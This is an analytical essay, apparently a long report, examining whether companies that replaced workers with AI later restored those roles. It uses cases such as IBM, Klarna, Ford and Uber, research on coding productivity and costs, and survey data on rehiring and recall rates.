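According to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026), IBM's head of HR, Nickle LaMoreaux, said that AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier, and that IBM therefore had to create "totally different jobs". She did not say that AI had failed at the old ones. Junior software developers now spend less time on routine code and more time with customers.

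Her main argument was that if a company stops hiring beginners, it will have too few experienced people to fill management jobs a few years later. Hiring them from competitors usually costs more than promoting its own staff. "There's no pipeline; the well simply dries up," she said in IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs*. This would be a good reason to hire beginners even if AI did all of its current work perfectly.

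IBM's new hiring might overlap with the old cut only in HR. Constantz reported that junior HR staff now step in when the chatbot falls short, correct its output and talk to managers, instead of answering every question themselves. If IBM had added people for this oversight, some of them would be filling restored roles. But Constantz describes a change in junior staff's duties, and IBM has not said that it refilled the couple of hundred jobs it cut.

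IBM's total headcount doesn't show whether the company restored the 200 HR jobs it replaced with AI. Krishna said headcount had gone up because savings from AI let the company invest elsewhere, including in programmers and salespeople. Shibu (2025), in *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO*, put the workforce at 270,300. Two hundred jobs are less than 0.1% of that, so IBM could grow or shrink by thousands of people without restoring any of them.

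### Two larger cuts

A list of reversals can't show how common they are, because it leaves out companies that cut jobs and never restored them. Some of those cuts are far larger than the famous reversals. The payments company Block cut about 4,000 jobs in early 2026 and gave AI as the main reason. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said on a podcast in 2025 that AI had allowed him to reduce the customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. That reduction may include attrition and moves to other jobs in the company.

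Either company may have since hired for some of the same work, but a few returning workers would change the total very little. If Block restored 45 jobs, the number that Commonwealth Bank saved, it would have refilled about 1% of those it cut. To restore a tenth, each company would need to hire about 400 people, more than all the engineers that Ford hired or promoted in three years.

### How the four cases compare

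| Company | What it cut because of AI | What it restored or added | What AI still does there | Type of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | 45 roles, planned but not carried out | All 45 | The voice bot was for simple queries, and the bank did not apologise for using it | Full reversal |
| Klarna | Service work; the AI did the equivalent of 700 full-time jobs | Some service workers, partly on demand | The work of more than 850 full-time service workers | Partial restoration |
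| Ford | No confirmed AI-attributed cut | About 350 engineers, hired or promoted | Inspects parts in 33 plants and tests software | Partial restoration of lost expertise, but not clearly of an AI cut |
| IBM | The work of a couple of hundred HR employees | Entry-level staff in redesigned jobs | Most common HR questions | New hiring in other roles |

Press lists group these different events together. The American Bazaar's *Companies reverse AI-driven layoffs as human workers return* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report, lists Ford, Commonwealth Bank and IBM. It is not clear that any of the three dismissed people because of AI, found that the AI could not do the work, and took them back, though a reader would naturally conclude that all three did.

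The article's account of Commonwealth Bank also goes beyond what the bank admitted. According to the article, the bank had already replaced more than 40 workers with voice bots, which then struggled and caused more calls. But the workers could still continue in their current roles. The union said calls were rising despite the bot, which is a weaker claim than saying the bot caused the increase. Calls can rise for many reasons, such as a change in fees or a fault in the bank's app.

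This kind of simplification affected accounts of Ford the most. The Tom's Guide headline *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI* and Bradley's (2026) summary in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* both present the case as a straightforward replacement, and Bradley's summary adds that Ford "fired" the engineers. These writers seem to have taken the number of engineers Ford added and assumed that it had earlier removed the same people. An AI incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, even lists the story as *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026). Yet according to the database's own note on one of the articles behind that entry, there was no indication that the AI systems had caused harm or malfunctioned.

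The four cases also provide only weak support for Gartner's February forecast about customer service. Ford's case involves engineers and IBM's involves HR staff, while Commonwealth Bank never had to rehire. Only Klarna fits the forecast reasonably well, and it would count as having rehired even though its AI now does more of the work.

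## Why did replacing workers with AI deliver less than planned?

Klarna's chatbot handled two-thirds of its customer service chats, yet the company resumed recruiting service workers. AI can do most of the tasks in a job without cutting most of the working time, because the remaining tasks often take the longest. Employers also have to pay for the software and for people to check its output. Many layoffs therefore saved much less than the dismissed workers' wages, though some still saved money.

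### The tasks that remain

A job is a bundle of tasks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that if AI does 90% of a job, people will spend their time on the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans writes that this could help or hurt workers. Lawyers who no longer review routine documents might give better advice and attract more clients, or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers.

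An employer planning layoffs also needs to know how much time staff spend on the enquiries a chatbot can't handle. Suppose a service worker handles 100 enquiries a day, of which 90 are simple and take three minutes each, and 10 are difficult and take 20 minutes each. A chatbot that handles all the simple ones would save 270 of the worker's 470 minutes, or 57%. A company with 100 such workers would still need about 43 of them. If it kept only 10 because the chatbot handled 90% of enquiries, each would have more than four days' work to do every day.

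The tasks in a job also affect one another. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue that when tasks complement each other, the usual AI exposure scores for jobs, which add up the risk task by task, overstate how many workers AI will displace. For example, a manager who spends less time on scheduling can prepare better for a difficult negotiation. The employer gets better work but not a lower wage bill, so a company that counted on those savings will be disappointed.

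Making AI good enough for the remaining tasks may be possible, but it can cost more than the wages it would save. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, modelled a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to pay for. Each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last, so the firm should stop when the next one would cost more than the labour it saves, and leave the rest of the task to people. They applied the model to 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting parts, and estimated that a firm acting alone could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for such tasks. Most of the saving came from automating part of a task.

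The 11% figure covers only computer vision, and it depends on how many firms share the development cost. Li and colleagues found that when one supplier sells the same system to a whole economy, far more automation is cost-effective and people usually keep only a small part of each automated task. A customer service chatbot is closer to that case than a system that one factory trains to recognise its own parts.

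### Work that nobody wrote down

Job descriptions leave out some of what employees do. In *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* (Bussewitz, 2026), Forrester analyst Betsy Summers says employers overlook work such as sensing colleagues' moods, holding impromptu meetings and building trust within a team. A company that lists a job's official duties and finds software for each one will leave this work out of its plan.

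Even official duties can be hard to hand over to AI. Experts told Bussewitz that companies often document their procedures poorly, including those for data processing and bookkeeping. A bookkeeper may know, for example, that one supplier sends every invoice twice. If the bookkeeper is laid off before anyone writes this down, the software may pay both invoices, and the bookkeeper won't be there to explain the mistake.

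Fear of replacement may make the problem worse by giving employees a reason to keep such knowledge to themselves instead of helping to write instructions for their replacement. *The effects of generative AI usage on employee knowledge behavior* cites a study of 311 Chinese employees that linked awareness of AI to hiding knowledge from colleagues, and another that linked hiding knowledge to job insecurity caused by AI. Neither study shows how much knowledge companies lost when they made AI layoffs.

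Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, told Bussewitz that chatbots frequently have to pass questions and complaints to a worker who can judge how serious they are and find a creative solution within the company's rules. After layoffs, the remaining workers get these harder cases one after another, without the easy calls that used to come in between. Each case takes longer than the old average, so a company that bases its staffing on that average will have too few workers.

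The law may also require companies to have people handle easy cases when customers ask. Gartner (2026) predicted in January that rules giving customers a right to speak to a human would increase the volume of service work involving people by 30% by 2028. It warned that companies might have to rehire, possibly at higher pay. The prediction depends on legislators passing such rules, and rehiring to comply with them would not show that the AI had answered badly.

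### The time it takes to check

In a Robert Half survey of 1,005 Canadian workers, reported by HR Reporter, checking generative AI's output for accuracy and refining it took up 33% of the time employees spent on AI-assisted tasks.

The figure is consistent with AI saving time. If a report used to take three hours and now takes one, including 20 minutes of checking, the employee still saves two hours. People also check and revise work they have done without AI, and the survey result as reported includes no figure for how long that takes. But an employer that counts only the 40 minutes spent producing the report will underestimate the staff it needs by a third. Such an underestimate fits the most common complaint in the Careerminds survey, that AI needed more oversight than expected.

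Programming offers better evidence, because software companies automatically record who writes and reviews each piece of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer, measured in pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The company reached the target after ten months.

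The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. Developers later undid about the same share of changes as before, so the lighter human review did no obvious damage, though He and colleagues call this a coarse measure of quality. The company had partly solved its oversight problem by using AI to check AI. That may be fine for an internal software tool, but it would be much riskier in a field such as law or medicine.

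### More code, but not many more releases

Writing more code helps a company only if the code ends up in something people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

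| Stage of the work | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes to the code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues' proposed explanation is that people still have to review, test and release the code, and AI had sped up those stages much less. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. This measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At zero, it can't at all, and the scarcer input limits output.

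An elasticity of substitution of 0.25 limits how much extra code can raise output. In a simplified version of the model that gives code and human effort equal weight, doubling the code while human effort stays fixed raises output by about 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

The difference between commits and releases matters to a company deciding how many programmers to dismiss. If each programmer produces 2.8 times as many commits but releases only 1.3 times as much software, the company would need about 77 programmers to release as much as 100 did before, so it could cut 23 jobs. A manager who looked only at commits might cut 64, because the remaining 36 could produce as many commits as the original 100. But those 36 would release only about 47% as much software, and the company would soon have to hire again.

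These data come mainly from public projects, and Demirer and colleagues warn that they do not cover software that companies build for internal use. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers also did not estimate an effect on releases for the most independent AI agents, because those agents can't release software themselves. Neither programmer study covers models released after May 2026. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them.

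### When the AI bill outruns the budget

Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after encouraging employees to use them, partly with a leaderboard that ranked teams by usage (Angelo, 2026, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*). Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the growing use to more useful features for customers, and that the link "is not there yet."

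Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, as Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) calculated that using two tools up to the limit would cost $36,000 a year per engineer, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's US software engineers. Many engineers presumably spend less. The same sum would be 60% of a $60,000 salary, so heavy AI use is much easier to justify for highly paid work.

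Uber, which TechSpot included in its article on the AI boomerang, overspent on tools for engineers who still worked there, not on replacements for engineers it had dismissed. The case is useful mainly because it shows how badly a large technology company can misjudge its AI costs. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer grew by a factor of about 1.7 over the same period, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

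By August, Uber was paying less per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies charge, and had four times as many employees using the most advanced tools, according to *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026). To cut costs, Uber had changed the default settings, reused stored prompts and shown engineers what they were spending. But its chief technology officer did not say whether the company was using more or less computing overall.

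A company's AI bill can rise even when the price per token falls. Rogelberg reports that, according to the consulting firm Bain, the cost of a token halved in the year to December 2025, while the number of tokens that companies used grew by 450%. Together, these changes would raise a company's bill to 2.75 times its old level. Companies may have got useful work from the extra tokens, but a budget based only on falling prices would have been far too small.

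In customer service, Gartner predicts that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved case by 2030, which is more than many offshore workers who serve consumers cost. It expects costs to rise as AI companies stop subsidising their prices and customers' cases become more complex. Clark adds in *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* that companies must also pay for software to coordinate the model, controls on its use and systems that supply it with company documents. AI could still be cheaper than local staff, since a worker who costs $60,000 a year and resolves 10,000 cases in that time costs $6 per case.

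In March 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 more than half of customer service organisations would double their technology spending without an equivalent reduction in staff. They might still cut some jobs, but not enough to pay for the technology. Gartner analyst Emily Potosky said in the same release that organisations were cutting service workers to fund AI, not because AI was fully ready to take over. If so, the wages saved were already committed to AI, and a plan that also counted them as profit would have counted the same money twice.

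### Whether cuts turn the remaining staff against AI

Mark Ma, the business professor who studied AI layoff announcements, argues that AI layoffs undermine the productivity gains they are supposed to deliver. He and his colleagues also examined millions of employee reviews on the website Glassdoor. Ma reports that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and that job security drew the most critical comments. Employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative when companies announced AI layoffs. Companies whose employees felt better about AI tended to be more productive.

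The drop after layoff announcements is fairly good evidence that layoffs change how employees feel about AI. The evidence that these feelings affect productivity is weaker, because the effect could run the other way or something else could cause both. Employees who have to use a bad AI tool will probably both dislike it and get less done. A company in financial trouble may also have unhappy staff, low productivity and layoffs, whatever it does with AI.

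Employees' attitudes toward AI also worsened generally. Glassdoor's economists found that the positive share of AI-related reviews fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026, according to HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*. But the people who mentioned AI in 2019 were probably a much smaller and more enthusiastic group. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) also cautions that people who post on Glassdoor do not represent the whole workforce.

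It is less clear that frightened employees use AI less. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,257 employees and found that those who felt AI was adding to their tasks and responsibilities used it more often, perhaps because frequent users notice more changes. Those who feared losing status tended to use it less, but the relationship was not consistently significant. Someone who fears dismissal might avoid AI out of resentment, or learn it quickly to look indispensable.

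*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) provides experimental evidence that social pressure can reduce AI use. In an online labour marketplace, workers competing for contract extensions relied less on AI when an HR evaluator could see their AI use, and their performance fell as a result. They feared appearing to lack confidence in their own judgement. The experiment did not involve layoffs, but job cuts could well make employees more anxious about how they look to the people who decide who stays.

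### Working out whether a cut saved money

A company's yearly net savings from replacing workers with AI are the wages it no longer pays minus the costs of AI, oversight, errors, severance and rehiring. As an example with invented figures, suppose a company cuts 100 jobs that each pay $60,000 and later decides it needs 30 of them back. It has to offer $66,000 for each restored job and spend $12,000 to recruit each person.

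| Millions of dollars | First year, no rehiring | First year, 30 rehired | Second year, 30 rehired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages saved on 100 jobs | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| AI | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Oversight | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Errors | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Severance | −1.50 | −1.50 | 0 |
| Pay for 30 restored roles | 0 | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Recruitment | 0 | −0.36 | 0 |
| **Balance** | **+1.00** | **−1.34** | **+0.52** |

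Without rehiring, the company gains $1 million in the first year, only a sixth of the wages it saved. Rehiring 30 people turns that into a loss of $1.34 million. In the second year, the company no longer pays for severance or recruitment and gains $0.52 million, even though it pays the 30 people more than before. A cut can therefore still save money after partial rehiring, although in this example the company does not recover its first-year loss until the fourth year.

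The table assumes that the company pays the 30 people for the whole first year. If they start halfway through, the first-year loss is only $0.35 million, and the company is $0.17 million ahead after two years. Survey results can therefore depend on how soon after the layoffs employers are questioned. Careerminds surveyed organisations that had made layoffs within the previous year, when severance and recruitment costs would have the largest effect. Some of those that reported a loss may since have made a net saving.

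If the company had cut only 70 jobs from the start, with the same AI, oversight and error costs, it would have lost $0.35 million in the first year and gained $0.70 million in each later year. Dismissing 30 people it needed cost it $0.99 million in the first year and $0.18 million a year afterwards in higher pay.

A small forecasting error can also wipe out the gain. If the AI bill rises by just over a third, the second-year gain of $0.52 million disappears, and AI spending at Uber and at the company in He's study rose much faster than that. The table leaves out savings on payroll taxes and benefits, which would increase the gain. It also leaves out lost customers and lost knowledge, which would reduce the gain and are harder to price. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, a study from the corporate card company Ramp, notes that there is little evidence on what businesses spend on AI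 and how that affects their workforce.

### Gartner's study of returns on AI

In the third quarter of 2025, Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies that had at least $1 billion in annual revenue and had tried or deployed AI agents or other automation. Gartner (2026) reported in May that about 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, and that the rate was nearly the same among those with high returns on the technology as among those with modest or negative returns. The press release's title states that AI layoffs "do not deliver returns".

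This does not show that cuts cause low returns. If they did, we would expect companies with low returns to have cut staff more often. Suppose that 100 companies have high returns and 100 have low returns, and that 80 in each group cut staff. Half of the companies that cut staff then have high returns, as do half of those that didn't, so whether a company cut staff doesn't help predict its returns.

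The result doesn't show that cuts are harmless either. Companies make cuts for different reasons. One may dismiss people because its AI works well, and another because its AI project has lost money. The comparison groups them together, so a benefit at the first could hide harm at the second. The reported comparison also doesn't account for the size of the cuts. About 80% of the companies made cuts, which left only about 70 without cuts for comparison.

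Press coverage overstated the finding. *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Gartner analyst Helen Poitevin said the companies with high returns were not the ones that reported AI-related cuts. But if the rates were nearly equal, about four-fifths of the companies with high returns had cut staff too. Poitevin may have meant that they made smaller cuts, but the release has no figures on the size of the cuts.

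Gartner advises companies to use AI to make workers more productive, which Angelo says the companies with the highest gains did. That link is also only an association, and the gains could have come first, since a company already getting good returns from AI has more money to spend on training. The study does support the more modest conclusion that cutting staff was not enough to produce a good return.

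### Where replacement worked, and the case against blaming AI

Some replacements did roughly what employers wanted. Klarna's chatbot and IBM's HR assistant kept doing work that people used to do, and about a fifth of respondents in the Careerminds survey said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational trouble. Li and colleagues' model would predict this for simple tasks with few parts, where replacing most of the labour is often the cheapest choice.

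Many researchers and consultants argue that the failures elsewhere came from poor deployment, not from the limits of AI. Holtom told Bussewitz that organisations spend too little time finding out how their work gets done before they automate it. Gartner (2026) surveyed 197 senior executives and business leaders in December 2025 and found that only 27% of executives had a comprehensive AI strategy, and 20% believed their workforce was ready for AI. Managers may not know who has the tools. Angelo cites a survey of nearly 4,000 workers by the research firm Great Place to Work. In it, 82% of executives said their company provided AI tools that helped them do their jobs better, but only 38% of employees without management duties agreed.

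Demirer also told Eastwood that the small rise in releases partly reflects workflows designed before AI existed. He suggested smaller teams, with more people assigned to the later stages that hold up a release. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), based on interviews and workshops with more than 50 companies, describes firms that used AI on the annoying bottlenecks that kept workers from the tasks they valued most. A company that does this may benefit greatly from AI without dismissing many people.

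The argument that employers deployed AI badly is hard to disprove, because someone can always say that a failed project needed better management. It is also largely compatible with the argument that AI itself is limited. An employer that dismisses people before testing whether AI can do their work has deployed it badly, and this matters because AI can't yet do all of that work.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gains from AI seem to have depended on both how it was deployed and the type of work. Conditions there were unusually favourable for AI, with no limits on what engineers could spend on the tools. Engineers who used AI heavily roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. This suggests that deployment matters, although the most productive engineers may have chosen to use AI more. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in newer code but by only 12%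 in code begun before 2022, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The management and the tools were the same, so the difference probably came from the work itself.

Output barely changed when the company announced its target. It doubled only ten months later, and the number of engineers contributing code grew during that time. If the company had dismissed half its engineers on the day of the announcement, it would have spent most of a year without them and without the full gain that was supposed to replace them.

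## Do the same people come back, and on what terms?

A company that regrets a job cut can hire different people, and few laid-off workers return to their old employer. The best evidence comes from Visier, which sells software for analysing personnel data. It examined the records of 2.4 million employees at 142 large organisations and found that about 5.3% of laid-off workers went back to the same employer. Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs* notes that this figure comes from companies' own hiring records rather than HR leaders' memories.

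Visier's data cover layoffs for any reason, and most of them had nothing to do with AI. According to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*, the records run from 2018 to 2024, and Visier counted people who returned within 15 months. Challenger has counted 214,218 AI-attributed job cuts in the United States since 2023, and only about 17,000 of them, or 8%, came before 2025.

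Axios reported that the rehiring rate had been fairly stable since 2018 but had recently risen. Visier researcher Andrea Derler said it was hard to tell why. Axios' headline linked the rehiring to AI layoffs, but there were so few AI layoffs in the period that they probably explain little of the rise.

Workers who returned came back after just under six months on average. Managers were 68% more likely to return than other employees, and high performers were more than twice as likely as everyone else. Visier takes this as a sign that companies keep dismissing good people by mistake, but a company that wants staff back will naturally call its best former employees first, even if it dismissed very few of them. Nita Chhinzer, a management professor at the University of Guelph, offers better support for Visier's view in Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026).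 She says managers consistently inflate performance reviews, which makes it hard to tell strong employees from weak ones when choosing whom to lay off.

### The ordinary rate of return

To judge whether a rehiring rate after AI layoffs is unusual, we need to know how often people return after other layoffs. Economists call such a return a recall. In *Recall and Unemployment*, Fujita and Moscarini (2017) used a large US household survey covering 1990 to 2013 and found that over 40% of workers who became unemployed went back to their last employer.

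That is more than seven times Visier's rate, mainly because it includes temporary layoffs. For example, a car plant may send its staff home while it changes models, and everyone expects them to return. The US survey counts a layoff as temporary if the worker has a return date or expects to return within six months. Fujita and Moscarini separated these workers from those who had lost their jobs with no sign of a recall. Among people who kept looking for work until they found it, about 46 in every 100 had been on temporary layoff, and 40 of those 46 returned to the same employer. About ten of the other 54 did.

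| Workers | Share who returned to the same employer |
|---|---|
| US, temporary layoffs, 1996–2013 | 85–87% |
| US, permanent separations, 1996–2013 | 17–24% |
| Austria, permanent separations | 19% |
| Germany, mass layoffs and closures | Up to 12% |
| Visier's large organisations, all layoffs, 2018–2024 | 5.3% |
| Massachusetts, mass layoffs in the early 1990s, workers in retraining | 4% |

Even the 17–24% for permanent separations is too high a benchmark for AI layoffs. It leaves out people who never found another job or who stopped looking, while Visier's rate is a share of everyone the companies laid off. It also includes small employers and trades in which people move back and forth between the same few firms. In the American Economic Association's *Back to work* (2017), Moscarini gives the example of an electrician in a small town with only a couple of possible employers. Fujita and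 Moscarini also had to estimate some of the recalls, because from 1996 the survey often recorded a returning worker's old employer as a new one after a long spell without work.

The German figure is closer to what happens in a large corporate layoff. Leenders (2024), in *Recall and the Scarring Effects of Job Displacement*, used administrative records to follow workers who lost their jobs when an establishment closed or shed at least a fifth of its staff. He tracked them for up to five years, and this longer period explains some of the gap between his 12% and Visier's 5.3%.

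Visier's rate is low compared with these figures. If a company laid off 1,000 people because of AI and later rehired 50 of them, that would be about normal for a large employer and would not show that its AI had failed. To find out whether people laid off because of AI are rehired unusually often, someone would have to compare these layoffs with others at similar companies. Visier could perhaps do this with newer records if its clients noted which layoffs they had attributed to AI.

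### Many restored roles, few returning workers

Companies can restore a large share of the jobs they cut while rehiring very few of the people who held them. In the Careerminds survey, the average company had restored between 26% and 60% of the roles. If 5.3% of the dismissed workers had returned to those companies, they would have filled between a tenth and a fifth of the restored roles. This estimate is rough because it applies a rate for all layoffs to AI layoffs. Still, other people would have to fill most of the restored jobs unless the true rate of return were several times higher.

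Suppose a company cuts 1,000 customer service jobs and later restores 400 of them.

| Who fills the restored roles | Roles |
|---|---|
| New hires with the old job title | 130 |
| New hires with a new title, such as chatbot supervisor | 90 |
| A contractor's employees in another country | 130 |
| Former service workers, with the old title | 50 |
| **Total** | **400** |

The company has restored 40% of the roles it cut, but only 5% of the people it dismissed have come back. An outsider would struggle to find all 400 restored roles, because only 270 are on the company's payroll, the contractor employs the rest, and a search for the old job title would find only 180.

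Delay is one reason so few people return. In Fujita and Moscarini's data, the chance of a recall drops sharply after the first month or two. If an employer takes six months to discover that its chatbot can't do the work, many of its former staff will have taken other jobs.

Some statistics make returning workers look far more common. ADP Research's *Boomerang hiring makes a comeback* reports that they made up 35% of new hires in March 2025, and nearly two-thirds in the information sector. These are shares of the people hired, whereas Visier's figure is a share of the people laid off. ADP also includes people who had resigned. In the example above, the 50 returning workers are 5% of those dismissed but 19% of the 270 people the company hired directly. If the company had restored fewer jobs, the same 50 workers would be a larger share of its hires.

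### What restored work pays, and where it goes

Forrester expects restored jobs to be offshore or lower paid, but there is very little evidence yet that they are. The headline results of the employer surveys don't show where the restored jobs are or what they pay.

The available pay records suggest the opposite. Visier found that returning workers received a 5% pay increase, compared with 2% for colleagues who had stayed. But managers and high performers return most often, and they are in a good position to negotiate. The figure also excludes newcomers and contractors' staff, the main subjects of Forrester's forecast. An employer could easily pay a few experienced people more to come back and send the rest of the work abroad. That would make Forrester right about wages and Gartner right that rehiring will cost more.

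A 5% raise is also poor compensation for a layoff. Someone earning $100,000 who is out of work for six months loses $50,000. If their raise is three percentage points larger than their colleagues', they earn about $3,000 a year more than if they had stayed, so making up the loss would take nearly 17 years. Severance pay or a temporary job would shorten that.

The extra pay costs employers very little. Visier supposes that finance companies let 83,000 people go in 2024 and rehired 7.5% of them at 3% higher pay. It puts the cost of the raises at $19 million and calls this a costly mistake. At Visier's assumed salary of $100,000, the 83,000 people would have earned $8.3 billion a year, so the extra pay is about 0.2% of the wages saved. Recruitment, severance and lost output probably cost far more.

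Terms can differ within one company. Besides testing on-demand work, Klarna began directly hiring a "small number" of highly skilled people for complex and sensitive cases, a spokesperson told Fortune for Hong's article. Those jobs may well be better than the ones Klarna cut.

Some restored roles may pay more because they require AI skills. PwC UK's *2026 AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) puts the average wage premium for workers with such skills at 34.2% in 2025, up from 11% a year earlier. Workers with these skills may differ from those without them in many other ways, so a dismissed worker who learned them could not count on a third more pay. Such a large increase in one year also suggests that the kinds of jobs included may have changed.

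### Entry-level workers

Newer employees are the least likely to get their jobs back. In Fujita and Moscarini's data, 34–44% of unemployed workers who had been in a job for less than a year returned to it, against about 64% of those who had been there for at least three years. These rates include temporary layoffs, so the difference between the groups matters more than the rates themselves. Visier found a similar pattern at large organisations, where employees with 10 to 15 years' service were 42% more likely to return than everyone else.

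If the restored work is mainly oversight, employers have even more reason to prefer experienced workers. Someone who has handled thousands of insurance claims can quickly spot a wrong decision by the software, while a recent graduate may not know what a correct one looks like. Ford chose veteran engineers for its design reviews, and its younger engineers benefited mostly as trainees.

The result could be a shortage of people who know the work well enough to check it. Pete Brown of PwC says AI is removing some of the routine work "that once acted as an apprenticeship". McKinsey's *How AI is—and isn’t—changing the future of work* also describes fewer roles and less movement between jobs for people early in their careers. Both firms sell advice on reorganising work, and neither finding is specifically about restored roles. An employer can respond by redesigning junior jobs, as IBM is doing.

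### What SHL's 19% measures

The strongest evidence that employers often invite workers back after AI layoffs comes from a survey of 2,036 employed adults, which SHL published on 29 October 2026. The research firm Propeller Insights carried it out online in June and July. Among American respondents, 19.1% said an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them back. The British figure was 13%, SmarterArticles reports.

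The 19% is a share of all American respondents, as the text of Hong's article confirms. His headline wrongly applies it only to workers whom AI had replaced, and Edison's *The AI Layoff Experiment Is Backfiring* repeats the mistake. The sample sizes also support the broader base. About 197 of the 1,029 Americans (19.1%) and 131 of the 1,007 Britons (13%) together make up 16% of the whole sample, the combined figure SHL reported.

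With the correct base, the result is very hard to believe. SHRM estimates that 5.1% of US wage and salary jobs, or about 7.9 million, are at high risk of displacement by automation, which implies a total of about 155 million jobs. If 19.1% of all wage and salary workers had lost a job to AI and been invited back, that would be nearly 30 million people, about 140 times the number of AI-attributed cuts that Challenger has counted.

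Challenger's count misses most layoffs, so total layoffs are a fairer test. Gallup quotes an official rate of 1.9 million layoffs a month for March 2026. At that rate, US employers would have laid off about 80 million people between ChatGPT's release and SHL's survey. For SHL's result to hold, AI must have replaced more than a third of those people, and their employers must then have wanted them back. Visier found that only about one in 20 laid-off workers returned for any reason.

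Many respondents must therefore have meant something less than losing a job to AI. Some may have had part of their work automated and then handed back, or been moved to another team for a few months. Others may have clicked "yes" carelessly, as is common in online surveys. SHL's figure for workers aged 18 to 24 is even higher, at 24%, although workers with little time in a job are usually the least likely to get it back. Young people may lose far more jobs to AI, or they may have interpreted the question more loosely.

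Even if every answer were accurate, the 19% would not be the share of workers replaced by AI who were later invited back. To calculate that share, we would also need to know how many were replaced and not invited back. SHL surveyed only people in work, so it missed those who lost a job to AI and were still looking for another. They are probably less likely to have been invited back.

### The conditions workers set

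SHL also reported what workers would want before going back.

| Condition | Share |
|---|---|
| A substantial pay increase | 51% |
| Specific guarantees about job security | 42% |
| Openness about how AI would be used in the role | 40% |
| Would refuse under any circumstances | 8% |

Among the Americans, about 30% also wanted an apology or acknowledgement from the company's leaders.

News reports disagree about whom these percentages cover. Canadian HR Reporter applies them to workers in general, while Tilo (2026), in *AI rebounding will cost more*, applies them to employees whom AI had replaced. According to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), the 8% comes from the roughly 326 people who said an employer had replaced them and asked them back. If so, only about 26 people said they would refuse, and the gap between job security and openness about AI is too small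 to be meaningful. The answers would also come from the same group whose size is so hard to believe, and some of those people may never have had to choose whether to return.

The low rate of refusal seems to conflict with what SHL's Lucy Beaumont told Bussewitz, that many people don't want to return to a company that laid them off. Both can be true if people are reluctant but need the money. The survey covers only what people wanted. Half wanted a substantial raise, while the returning workers in Visier's records received a 5% raise.

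The demand for job security makes sense given the research on recalls. Leenders found that German workers who returned after a mass layoff were almost six percentage points more likely to lose their job again in the first few years than those who went elsewhere. One year after the layoff, the returning workers earned about 43% less than similar workers who had never lost their jobs, while those who went elsewhere earned 36.5% less. Ten years later, both groups earned about 30% less. The returning workers lost more at first mainly because they had waited to go back, while many of the others had moved straight into a new job.

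Other research is more favourable to going back. Kodrzycki, in *Using Unexpected Recalls to Examine the Long-Term Earnings Effects of Job Displacement*, studied Massachusetts workers who had enrolled in retraining after permanent layoffs. A decade later, those who had not been recalled were earning 11–17% less than those who had returned to their old employers. Her sample was narrower than Leenders', and only about 4% of such workers returned, so employers may have picked the ones with the best prospects. Fujita and Moscarini also found that returning workers stayed in their jobs longer than people who joined a new employer, but their data include many temporary layoffs at healthy companies, which are safer to return to than a company that has just dismissed a fifth of its staff.

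Brooks Holtom, the Georgetown management professor, suggested to Bussewitz that workers ask for a renewable one-year contract with a payment if the employer ends it early. An employer that expects to need the worker gives up little by agreeing. The payment also makes it more expensive to dismiss them again when a better AI model comes out.

### What unions and works councils have obtained

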